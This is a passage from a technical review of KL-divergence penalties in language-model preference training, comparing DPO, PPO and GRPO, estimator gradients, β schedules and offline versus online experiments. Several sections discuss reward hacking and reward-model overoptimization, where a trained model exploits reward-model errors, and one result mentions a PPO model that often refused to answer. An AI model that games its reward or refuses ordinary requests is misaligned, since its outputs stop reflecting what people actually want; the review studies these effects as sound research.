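DPO and its variants compute their losses on recorded responses, so β cannot directly penalise other responses the model learns to write. PPO and GRPO apply the KL penalty, weighted by β, to responses the current model has just produced. The penalty therefore limits drift from the reference model, provided the code computes its gradient correctly. Yet many recent runs with checkable rewards set β to zero.

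### Where the penalty enters

In PPO, the trainer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward of each sampled response, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues did in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual token-by-token version, in which each token's reward is −β times its log-ratio, and the reward model's score is added to the last token's reward. Suppose a three-token response scores 2, its log-ratios are 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, and β is 0.05. The token rewards are then −0.025, +0.01 and 1.95. The middle token gets a small bonus because the model now gives it less probability than the reference does.

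GRPO adds β times a KL estimate to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, so β has a different meaning than in PPO. Standard GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group but does not divide the penalty. If two of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the standard deviation is 0.43, and dividing by it makes the reward 2.3 times as large relative to the penalty. In PPO the penalty is already part of the reward, so any later rescaling affects both equally. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which uses both methods, warns that the two methods' β values are not directly comparable.

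In the three-response example, online sampling would correct an error that DPO does not. The data compared only B and C, and a model that answered A 99% of the time minimised the DPO loss. An online method would sample A almost every time and, at β = 1, give it a total reward of 0 − 0.68. When it sampled C, the total would be 2 + 3.44, where the 3.44 arises because C is much less likely than under the reference model. Both results push the model back towards C, but the correction may be slow because the model produces C less than once in 150 attempts.

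### Estimators with the right value and the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, but differentiating an accurate estimate of the divergence can give a useless gradient. Changing the model's parameters changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often the model writes that response. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it captures only the change in the log-ratio.

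Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the expected gradients of the three common KL estimators when used as losses. The plain estimate, k1, has an expected gradient of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the model, whatever the value of β. The squared estimate, k2, gives a biased value of the KL but the correct gradient. GRPO's usual choice, k3, gives the gradient of the forward KL, from the reference to the model, instead of the reverse KL in the RLHF objective.

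*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly the KL penalty pulls on a sampled response under the correct gradient and under k3. The correct gradient multiplies the response's log-probability gradient by log(π/π_ref), while k3 multiplies it by 1 − π_ref/π. In the table, a positive number means the response's probability is lowered, and a negative number means it is raised.

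| Probability relative to the reference | Correct pull | Pull from k3 as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 10 times higher | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 10% higher | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 10 times lower | −2.3 | −9 |
| 100 times lower | −4.6 | −99 |

The two gradients nearly agree when the policy and the reference model give a response similar probabilities. When the policy's probability is much higher, k3's gradient with respect to the log-probability never exceeds 1, so the penalty acts relatively weakly on the responses whose probability has risen most. When the policy's probability is much lower, the response is rarely sampled, but a single sample can cause a very large update.

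Using k3 as a loss also changes the optimal model. Tang and Munos give the new optimum as βπ_ref/(λ − r), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example, treating each response as a single token, the k3 loss changes the result only slightly at β = 1, raising C's probability from 53% to 57%. At β = 0.1, the correct penalty leaves almost no probability on A and B, but the k3 loss leaves about 5%. The same β therefore allows different amounts of drift in libraries that use different estimators.

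Token-by-token losses introduce another error in long responses. An early token affects which tokens follow it, and therefore the later KL penalties, but these losses ignore that effect. PPO accounts for it by counting later penalties against earlier tokens.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested four of the possible combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

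| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient for a whole response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token, ignoring later tokens | Stable, but lower scores than k1 in the reward |

The collapse has a plausible mechanism. When a token becomes less likely under the policy than under the reference, the KL term should increase its reward. But k3 is never negative, so using it as the KL penalty in the reward penalizes the token instead. This makes the token even less likely, which increases the next penalty.

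At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by an average of 6% on maths and 19% on college science for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama (all relative to the lower score). But the same β can constrain the two methods by different amounts, and lower values of β gave better results under both, so part of the advantage could come from a weaker effective penalty. Comparing the methods at equal drift from the reference model would separate that effect from any advantage of the method itself.

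These errors matter less when the model stays close to its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths at β = 0.001 and found that the correct gradient and the k3 gradient gave similar reward at each level of drift from the reference. When they trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B one, starting far from the target, the k3 loss did little to reduce the intended divergence.

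The fix takes only a few lines of code. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) logs the value of k3 but passes the gradient of k2 to the optimiser. But even the correct formulas assume that the current model wrote the responses. If an older copy wrote them, the trainer has to reweight them by how likely the current model is to write them, and Liu and colleagues report that GRPO-style code usually omits this step for the penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each form of the penalty needs.

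An imperfect KL penalty can still help when samples are stale. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles using samples generated by earlier versions of the model. At β = 0.005, adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss kept training stable in settings where it was unstable without a penalty.

### A controller that holds drift at a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different levels of drift. This made the runs hard to compare, so in some experiments they fixed a target drift and let a feedback controller adjust β:

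$$\beta_{\text{new}}=(1+0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}},\qquad e=\min\left(0.2,\ \max\left(-0.2,\ \frac{D}{T}-1\right)\right)$$

Here D is the measured drift, T is the target and e is the relative error after clipping. Clipping limits the error to 20% in either direction, so β changes by at most 2% per update. One of their experiments used a target of 8 nats. The table starts from β = 0.1 and uses invented drift readings.

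| Update | Measured drift (nats) | Relative error | After clipping | β multiplied by | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +0.50 | +0.20 | 1.02 | 0.1020 |
| 2 | 9 | +0.125 | +0.125 | 1.0125 | 0.1033 |
| 3 | 7 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.9875 | 0.1020 |

At the maximum rate, β takes 35 updates to double. This slow response protects training from noisy readings, but a model that drifts quickly can get far past the target before β rises enough to restrain it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run in which this happened to PPO with adaptive control starting at β = 0.05. The reward began to fall partway through because drift had grown so large that the penalty outweighed the reward.

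Ivison and colleagues observed in 2024 that most recent implementations had returned to a fixed β, but some still use a controller. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses one with added terms for the accumulated error and its rate of change. It aims for a KL of 0.15 nats per token, within a range of 0.10 to 0.20. Over a 500-token response, that target amounts to 75 nats. With a controller, researchers choose a target KL instead of β. The target is easier to interpret, but choosing it still requires evidence about how much drift is safe.

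### Sensitivity to β with a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that human ratings of its models were best when the KL coefficient β was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when it was 0 or 2.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested whether the KL penalty improves true quality at a given level of drift. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its labels. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against one of the reward models trained on those labels, with several penalty strengths.

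The true score depended only on the drift, so a stronger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training early would have done. The stronger penalty also raised the imitation's score at each level of drift, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. If this holds generally, a developer with a trustworthy judge could save checkpoints and choose among them instead of tuning β. But Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to other settings.

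The safe range of β also depends on how accurate the reward model is. Ivison and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 with PPO at values of β between 0.01 and 0.05. As β fell, overall performance dropped sharply with a 13B reward model but held up much better with a 70B one. The best β was lower with the larger reward model, and they settled on 0.0325 for it and 0.05 for the smaller one. This fits the formula for the ideal model, which divides errors in the reward by β before exponentiating them.

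The lowest β gave the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but accuracy on grade-school maths fell. Testing on AlpacaEval 2 alone could have missed that drop. GPT-4's preferences had shaped both the reward models and AlpacaEval 2, so optimising the reward more closely also raised the win rate.

Later sweeps mostly favour smaller coefficients than the researchers' defaults. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling*, PPO on a 1-billion-parameter model reached a higher true score at β = 0.03 than at the 0.05 used in the main experiments. The largest effect appears in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which uses online DPO with a language model as the training judge. The peak true rating rose from 357 Elo points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, which implies that the better model should win almost 99% of comparisons. The corresponding smoothed KL readings were 0.06 and 0.89. The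 model had barely moved at β = 0.1, so much of the gap may reflect too little training progress. The sweep also does not show where quality would begin to fall, because 0.002 was the lowest value tested.

For a given amount of drift, a fixed β may not give the best results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides training into rounds and compares two ways of loosening the constraint. One divides β by the round number, and the other keeps β fixed but makes the current model the new reference at each round. As with TR-DPO, the two would be equivalent if every round reached its optimum. In practice, lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference worked better still. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the model near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable, which lowering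 β does not do.

### Training with β at zero

The main reason for the KL penalty weakens when a program can check the answer, because a maths checker does not become less accurate as the model's style moves away from the reference. Lambert notes that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model.

Theory gives another reason why a small penalty should hardly matter here. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal model's odds of answering correctly are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). If the reference succeeds 25% of the time, the ideal model succeeds 48% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, as β approaches zero, the ideal model approaches the reference model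 restricted to its correct answers. The KL divergence of that restricted model from the reference is log(1/0.25), or 1.4 nats. At β = 0.001, the resulting penalty is 0.0014 points of reward, while average reward rises by 0.75.

Setting β to exactly zero removes the preference for that particular solution, so any model that always answers correctly has the maximum reward, including one that answers a given question in the same words every time. Which of these models training reaches depends on the path the optimization takes.

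Measured differences are small and vary in direction. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and reports an average maths accuracy of 54.0% without the KL penalty and 53.4% with it, up from 41.5% before training. *AGPO* (2026) tested a variant of GRPO whose updates mainly lower the probability of wrong answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 43.7% at β = 0, 43.0% at 0.0005 and 42.5% at 0.001. Removing the penalty also did not lower the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was right, so there was no sign that the model had lost useful variety.

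*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, is a counterexample. For the small Gemma 4 E4B model, it compares β = 0 with a schedule that starts at 0.005, drops to 0.001 after 40 steps and reaches zero after 80. The schedule gave about 2% better accuracy. Without any penalty, the model's entropy (a measure of how varied its choices are) collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell more slowly and the model was still improving after step 100. Lambert reports, however, that in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the developers chose β = 0.

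Several things still limit drift from the starting model when the KL penalty is removed. Gao and colleagues found that PPO's built-in restraint on each update made this drift grow much more slowly, although clipping doesn't cap the total. Short training also matters, since *AGPO* reports that performance without the penalty declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

For agents that use tools over many turns, the more pressing problem is often the gap between the model in training and the copy that generated the responses. Software differences and delays can cause the two to assign different probabilities to the same tokens. In TMax, instability was absent in tasks with fewer than five assistant turns and increased beyond ten. Lambert reports that newer methods ignore tokens on which the two copies differ too much. This limits how far the model in training can move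 from the copy that generated the responses, but not how far it can move from the original model.

### Why online training can stay close by itself

Sampling from the current model itself limits how far training moves it from its starting point, even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They ran dozens of settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. GRPO improved on the new task with almost no loss on the other benchmarks, while SFT reached similar scores only by losing earlier abilities. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

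Forgetting tracked the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. A simple curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues used the forward KL, while the other measurements of drift here use the reverse KL. In the small experiment, the reverse KL did nearly as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

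To find the cause, they used the science task to vary separately whether the model wrote its own responses and whether training made wrong responses less likely. Training only on the model's own correct answers gave results similar to GRPO's. SimPO, which makes wrong answers less likely but uses responses collected beforehand, gave results similar to SFT's. These findings contradict concurrent work by Lai and colleagues, who attribute the effect to negative examples. The SimPO result is weaker evidence about DPO, because SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the trained model drifts.

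Two models can be equally accurate but drift from the reference by different amounts. Suppose answers B and C are correct and A is wrong, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. Keeping only the model's correct samples gives B 60% and C 40%, a drift of 0.69 nats. SFT on demonstrations that always answer C also reaches perfect accuracy, but drifts 1.61 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct model closest to the reference, among those the policy can represent.

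Real updates only approximate this. In a model that stores one score per response, the first expected gradient step raises B's score 1.5 times as much as C's because the model samples B more often. The more common correct answer therefore becomes even more likely relative to the rarer one, which may contribute to the loss of entropy in runs without a penalty.

SFT can also keep a model close to its starting point without online sampling. In the image experiment, a model fine-tuned on labels chosen to minimise the divergence forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. The language models had only 3 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not study online training on stale samples, so the size of the effect in large asynchronous runs is unknown.

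### Why learned reward models are different

The convergence proof needs a reward with only two values. Once every answer is correct, a checker's reward provides no further training signal. But a reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score. Standard GRPO magnifies small differences because it divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 5.01, 5.02, 5.03 and 5.04 produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without a penalty, the best model under such a reward always gives the single highest-scoring response, however unlikely it was at the start.

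The highest-scoring response may be a bad one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) attributes much of the damage from reward hacking to advantages (a response's score minus the average) with the wrong sign. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The third is below the average of 0.6, so training should make it less likely. If the reward model overrates it by 0.6, its score becomes 1.0, the average rises to 0.75, and training makes it more likely instead. The model then writes more responses of that kind, and because training uses samples from the current model, this reinforces the mistake.

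Their remedy gives less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model. It had a higher win rate than the alternatives in most of their tests on summarisation and instruction following. Ziegler and colleagues had addressed the same problem in 2019 by collecting new human judgements on the current model's responses and retraining the reward model during the run. On Reddit summaries, people preferred the resulting model 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's responses. On the simpler task of continuing text in a given style, the new judgements made little difference.

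## Offline and online training compared in experiments

Most experiments find that online training produces a better model than offline DPO. They seldom show how much of the gap comes from fresh samples, because the online method often also has a better reward signal, more careful tuning or far more compute.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison trains DPO and the online method's reward model on the same preference pairs. If the reward model learns from extra pairs, the additional human judgements may explain the result. The feedback should also come from the same source. A program that tests every answer gives PPO an almost perfect reward signal, so DPO should then train on pairs labelled by that program.

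Experiments that compare offline and online training need to measure how far each model drifts from the reference model, because two models may differ only in where they sit on the same tradeoff between reward and drift. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues measured drift in their experiment on film reviews but not in the one on summaries. Using the same KL coefficient β does not make drift equal across methods, since DPO, PPO and GRPO use the coefficient in different ways.

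Tuning effort and compute are the hardest to match between offline and online training. The gap that Mahadik and colleagues found between DPO's best and worst settings is large enough to reverse many rankings of methods. Most of the time in online training goes to generating responses, so the same compute could be used offline to train on more data or test more settings.

A method can produce the best model in a paper and still be unstable, for example if one in three training runs collapses. The direct measures of stability are the spread in results between training seeds, the share of runs that collapse and the share of outputs in a valid format. Researchers rarely repeat a training run, so much of the evidence on stability comes from failures they mention in passing.

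### Equal drift on four datasets

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, matched drift more carefully than anyone else discussed here. They used IPO, which pulls each pair's margin towards a fixed target, for both offline and online training, so only the source of the responses differed. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judges and relabelled four public datasets: summaries, helpfulness dialogue, harmlessness dialogue and side-by-side chats from Chatbot Arena. Offline IPO trained on the relabelled pairs. Online IPO used labels from a smaller preference model trained on those same pairs.

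Tang and colleagues trained T5 models with 770 million parameters. For each checkpoint, they plotted the win rate against the drift, estimated by summing exact divergences over token positions. On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as the model drifted, and online IPO generally had the higher win rate at the same drift. Its peak win rate was also higher, by a wide margin on the summary and helpfulness datasets and a narrower one on the other two.

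The online runs used a single configuration: β = 0.1, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 4,000 steps. For offline IPO, the researchers pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths. This gave the offline method more chances to do well at each level of drift, which makes the online method's advantage more convincing. But earlier work had already tuned the online configuration extensively on summaries, one of the two datasets with the largest gap. The offline runs also used only β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, so none had a weaker KL constraint than the online runs.

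The loss in the main text appears to contain a misprint that matters to anyone reusing these values. It gives the target margin as β/2, so a larger β would push the two responses further apart, which contradicts the accompanying explanation that a larger β means stronger regularisation. The general formula in the appendix implies the usual target of 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, that is a hundred times the printed target.

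The models were small even for 2024. The gap between offline and online training narrowed only slowly as models grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where the two methods were about level at 3 billion. The runs at these larger sizes also used smaller batches and fewer steps to save compute. All prompts came from the training splits, so the experiment does not test how well either method generalises to new prompts. Tang and colleagues also did not try to match compute between the two methods.

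### Carefully tuned PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on dialogue and programming. They also tested iterative DPO, which generates new responses with the latest model, labels them and trains again. Their experiments show how much the ranking of these methods can depend on tuning. On the easiest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% after SFT, counting a problem as solved if any of five programs passed its tests. PPO with a batch size of 64 lowered this to 18.0%, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO.

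Xu and colleagues then raised PPO to 44.4% by normalising the advantages within each batch, increasing the batch size to 512, and letting the reference model slowly follow the model being trained. They tuned DPO much less. In the main runs, they kept β at 0.1 and the learning rate at 10⁻⁶, and varied only the batch size.

| Test | Model | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
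| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory problems | Code Llama 7B | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS, introductory problems | Code Llama 13B | 33.7% | – | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS, introductory problems | Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest, harder problems | Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

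DPO scored zero on CodeContest in Xu and colleagues' experiments. After one epoch, the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. PPO had learned from tests of its own programs, while DPO had seen only correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. This difference cannot fully explain the result, because iterative DPO on APPS also used test results and still did worse than SFT at every model size. Too high a learning rate could also cause a collapse after one epoch, and Xu and colleagues did not report trying a lower one.

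The dialogue results are less clear than the reward scores suggest. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO on 42, DPO on 30 and neither on 28. If each model were equally likely to win, a split at least this uneven among the 72 prompts with a winner would occur about one time in five. Human raters preferred PPO to DPO by 45 to 29, which is somewhat stronger evidence, but they preferred it to iterative DPO by only 38 to 33.

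In the main results on a safety dataset, PPO gave much more helpful answers than DPO and a similar share of safe ones. However, the two models trained on different sets of preference pairs. The appendix reports results for both methods on three versions of the data and measures helpfulness relative to a published model.

| Pairs in the training data | PPO: helpfulness, safe answers | DPO: helpfulness, safe answers |
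|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.69, 99.5% | −1.62, 71.8% |
| No pairs with two unsafe responses | 5.88, 92.6% | 2.46, 80.8% |
| Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response | −8.04, 94.9% | −2.86, 95.8% |

The main results compare PPO's score from the top row with DPO's score from the bottom row. Within each row, PPO scored higher on the two larger versions of the data, and DPO scored higher on the smallest. PPO trained on the smallest version often refused to answer because its reward model had learned only about safety. PPO's advantage on the full data is large, even though DPO started from a model with additional fine-tuning on safe responses, but it depends on what the reward model learns from the preference pairs.

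Xu and colleagues also compared how sensitive DPO and PPO were to β and to the starting model. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 barely changed DPO's dialogue score, which stayed between 0.597 and 0.611. PPO was more sensitive in this narrow range, scoring 0.720 at β = 0.05 and 0.629 at 0.2, although its lowest score was still above DPO's highest. DPO was much more sensitive to the starting model. When they replaced the fine-tuned 13B model with the raw pretrained one on APPS, DPO's average score fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%.

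### The algorithm beside the data and the reward model

Ivison and colleagues treated the two methods more equally. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 on five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. Before the main runs, they tried three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and four values of β and several batch arrangements for PPO. Each score below is an average across six skills, measured on 11 benchmarks.

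| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered much more, since DPO's score varied by 6.3 points across these five datasets and by 9.5 points across the 14 that Ivison and colleagues tried. Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one added 0.6 points to PPO's score on UltraFeedback. Training the 13B reward model on a broader mixture of data lowered PPO's score by 0.6 points, even though it improved the reward model's own benchmark score.

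The difference between PPO and DPO also varied widely by skill. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average advantage of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO had made the model much less safe. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

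A paired test across the five datasets gives p < 0.05 for PPO's overall advantage, but each method was run only once on each dataset. PPO scored 62.2 on UltraFeedback in the paper's main comparison and 61.7 in a later test of training speed, which the paper describes as using the same set-up. If those were separate runs, the difference suggests that repeated runs might vary by almost as much as PPO's average lead.

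In that speed test, the standard PPO run took 60 hours, more than 95% of which was spent generating responses. Using batches eight times larger for generation cut the time to 12 hours but lowered the score to 61.1, about the same as DPO's 61.0. The larger batches also severely destabilised training until the researchers changed when the code computed log-probabilities and value estimates.

Other PPO runs failed too. Training for more than one epoch sometimes caused a complete collapse, and a Llama 3 8B run that added maths and coding prompts scored 58.9, below the 61.3 that the model had scored before preference training. Without those prompts, PPO scored 64.9 or 65.8, depending on the reward model, and DPO scored 64.1. These results suggest that PPO can produce a better final model but carries a higher risk of a wasted run, though Ivison and colleagues did not count how often either method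 failed.

### The same loss with fresher and staler responses

By 2025, GRPO had largely replaced PPO in research on reasoning, and online DPO had become a practical alternative to both. Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online DPO with GRPO, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For offline DPO, this model generated all the responses before training began. In many other comparisons, the offline responses come from a different model, so they differ from the trained model's own output from the start, in addition to becoming outdated as training proceeds.

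In the mathematics experiments, a program checked each answer, and each DPO pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. The table shows accuracy on three tests. In it, s is the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
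| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and a little under half on NuminaMath. Differences among the four methods that used fresher responses are too small to rank them. The paper reports standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points on Math500 and 4 to 5 points on AMC23. These are based on what it calls 50 seeds, which are 50 answers to each problem sampled from one trained model, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

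Some of the online runs' advantage on maths may come from greater freedom to drift from the starting model. All the DPO runs used β = 0.1, but the offline run kept the reference model fixed, while the online and semi-online runs updated it along with the generator, which weakens the constraint. Lanchantin and colleagues did not report drift for any run.

The experiment on open-ended instructions avoids this problem, because every DPO run had the same fixed reference model and the same β of 0.01. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. Two columns in the paper's main table appear to be swapped, since their values disagree with a later table and have the wrong type of error margin. The table below switches them back. AlpacaEval scores are length-corrected win rates, and the column headings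 name the judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

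Online DPO beat offline DPO by at least 12 points in every column, far more than sampling noise, and neither judge was the reward model used in training. The ranking of online DPO and GRPO was less consistent. Online DPO led by 8 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge, but GRPO led by 4 points on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o.

However, online DPO received far more feedback than offline DPO. Training used 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, so each prompt came up to about 48 times. Online DPO generated and scored new responses each time. If the offline run kept one pair per prompt, it trained on about 1,000 different pairs, while the online run trained on up to 48,000. The researchers did select the best checkpoint from each run, which protects offline DPO from the worst effects of repetition. A fairer offline run would draw 48,000 pairs from the starting model before training,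 to separate the benefit of more feedback from the benefit of feedback on the current model's responses.

GRPO also learned from every response in a group, while DPO used one pair per prompt, but this difference seems to have mattered little. On maths, pairing every correct response with every incorrect one did not noticeably improve DPO, and neither did adding the GRPO loss. Increasing GRPO's group from 8 to 12 responses did not help either.

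### How the online runs failed

Lanchantin and colleagues describe several kinds of instability, most of which affected the online runs. DPO training often diverged suddenly, which they addressed in the maths runs by raising Adam's constant ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. With a tiny ε, Adam takes steps of roughly normal size even when the gradient is almost zero and mostly noise.

Raising ε can also cause a low β to slow DPO's first steps. This happens when β is below a threshold proportional to ε, so the change would raise Kruzhilov's estimate of the threshold for Qwen3-4B from about 7 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.007. Nobody has measured the threshold for this 8B model, but a developer who copies the larger ε and then lowers β may slow training.

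On maths, models trained by online DPO with a fixed reference model sometimes began to write very short answers, and their validation reward fell. Short answers were more often correct at the start of training, which probably caused this collapse. Updating the reference model made it less likely. On open-ended prompts, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The researchers therefore chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward, which limits the problem but does not correct the reward model's bias.

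The model's entropy fell sharply in all the maths runs except the offline one. It may have fallen in offline DPO too, but the measurement used responses generated before training and could not reveal a change. An entropy bonus, tried at four strengths, did not reliably keep entropy stable. GRPO was less stable when its loss averaged over the tokens of each response. On open-ended prompts, semi-online DPO was too unstable at s = 100, which corresponds to about three passes through the prompts between updates.

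Training can also damage other skills even when the average score is good. The next table shows the results when the researchers trained online DPO on one kind of task and tested it on both kinds, with GPT-4o judging the chat benchmarks.

| Training with online DPO | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Maths | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
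| Chat | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone doubled the model's AlpacaEval score but lowered its Math500 score by 12 points. Mixing in maths problems prevented the loss. The paper has no offline run in this test, so it is unclear whether offline DPO would have gained less on chat but kept more of the model's mathematical ability.

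### Valid output at different values of β

In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (September 2026) swept β for both offline and online training and measured how often the model gave an invalid answer. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into loudspeaker settings. The model must answer with two numbers in square brackets, each between −6 and 6, and any other text is invalid.

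Stylianou and colleagues used about 90,000 recorded listener choices to estimate, for each request, how often listeners accepted each setting when it was offered. These estimates served as the rewards. GRPO received the reward for each setting it proposed and −1 for invalid output. DPO trained on pairs labelled using the same estimates, and the rejected responses included invalid outputs. The test requests were about vocal clarity, which did not appear in the training data. In the table, quality ranges from 0 for invalid output or the least popular setting to 1 for the most popular.

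| β | Model | GRPO: valid output | GRPO: quality | DPO: valid output | DPO: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5B | 100% | 0.44 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1.5B | 100% | 0.52 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.5B | 100% | 0.49 | 47% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 1.5B | 100% | 0.53 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5B | 100% | 0.52 | 81% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.5B | 100% | 0.53 | 69% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.5B | 94% | 0.50 | 98% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.5B | 100% | 0.51 | 10% | 0.07 |

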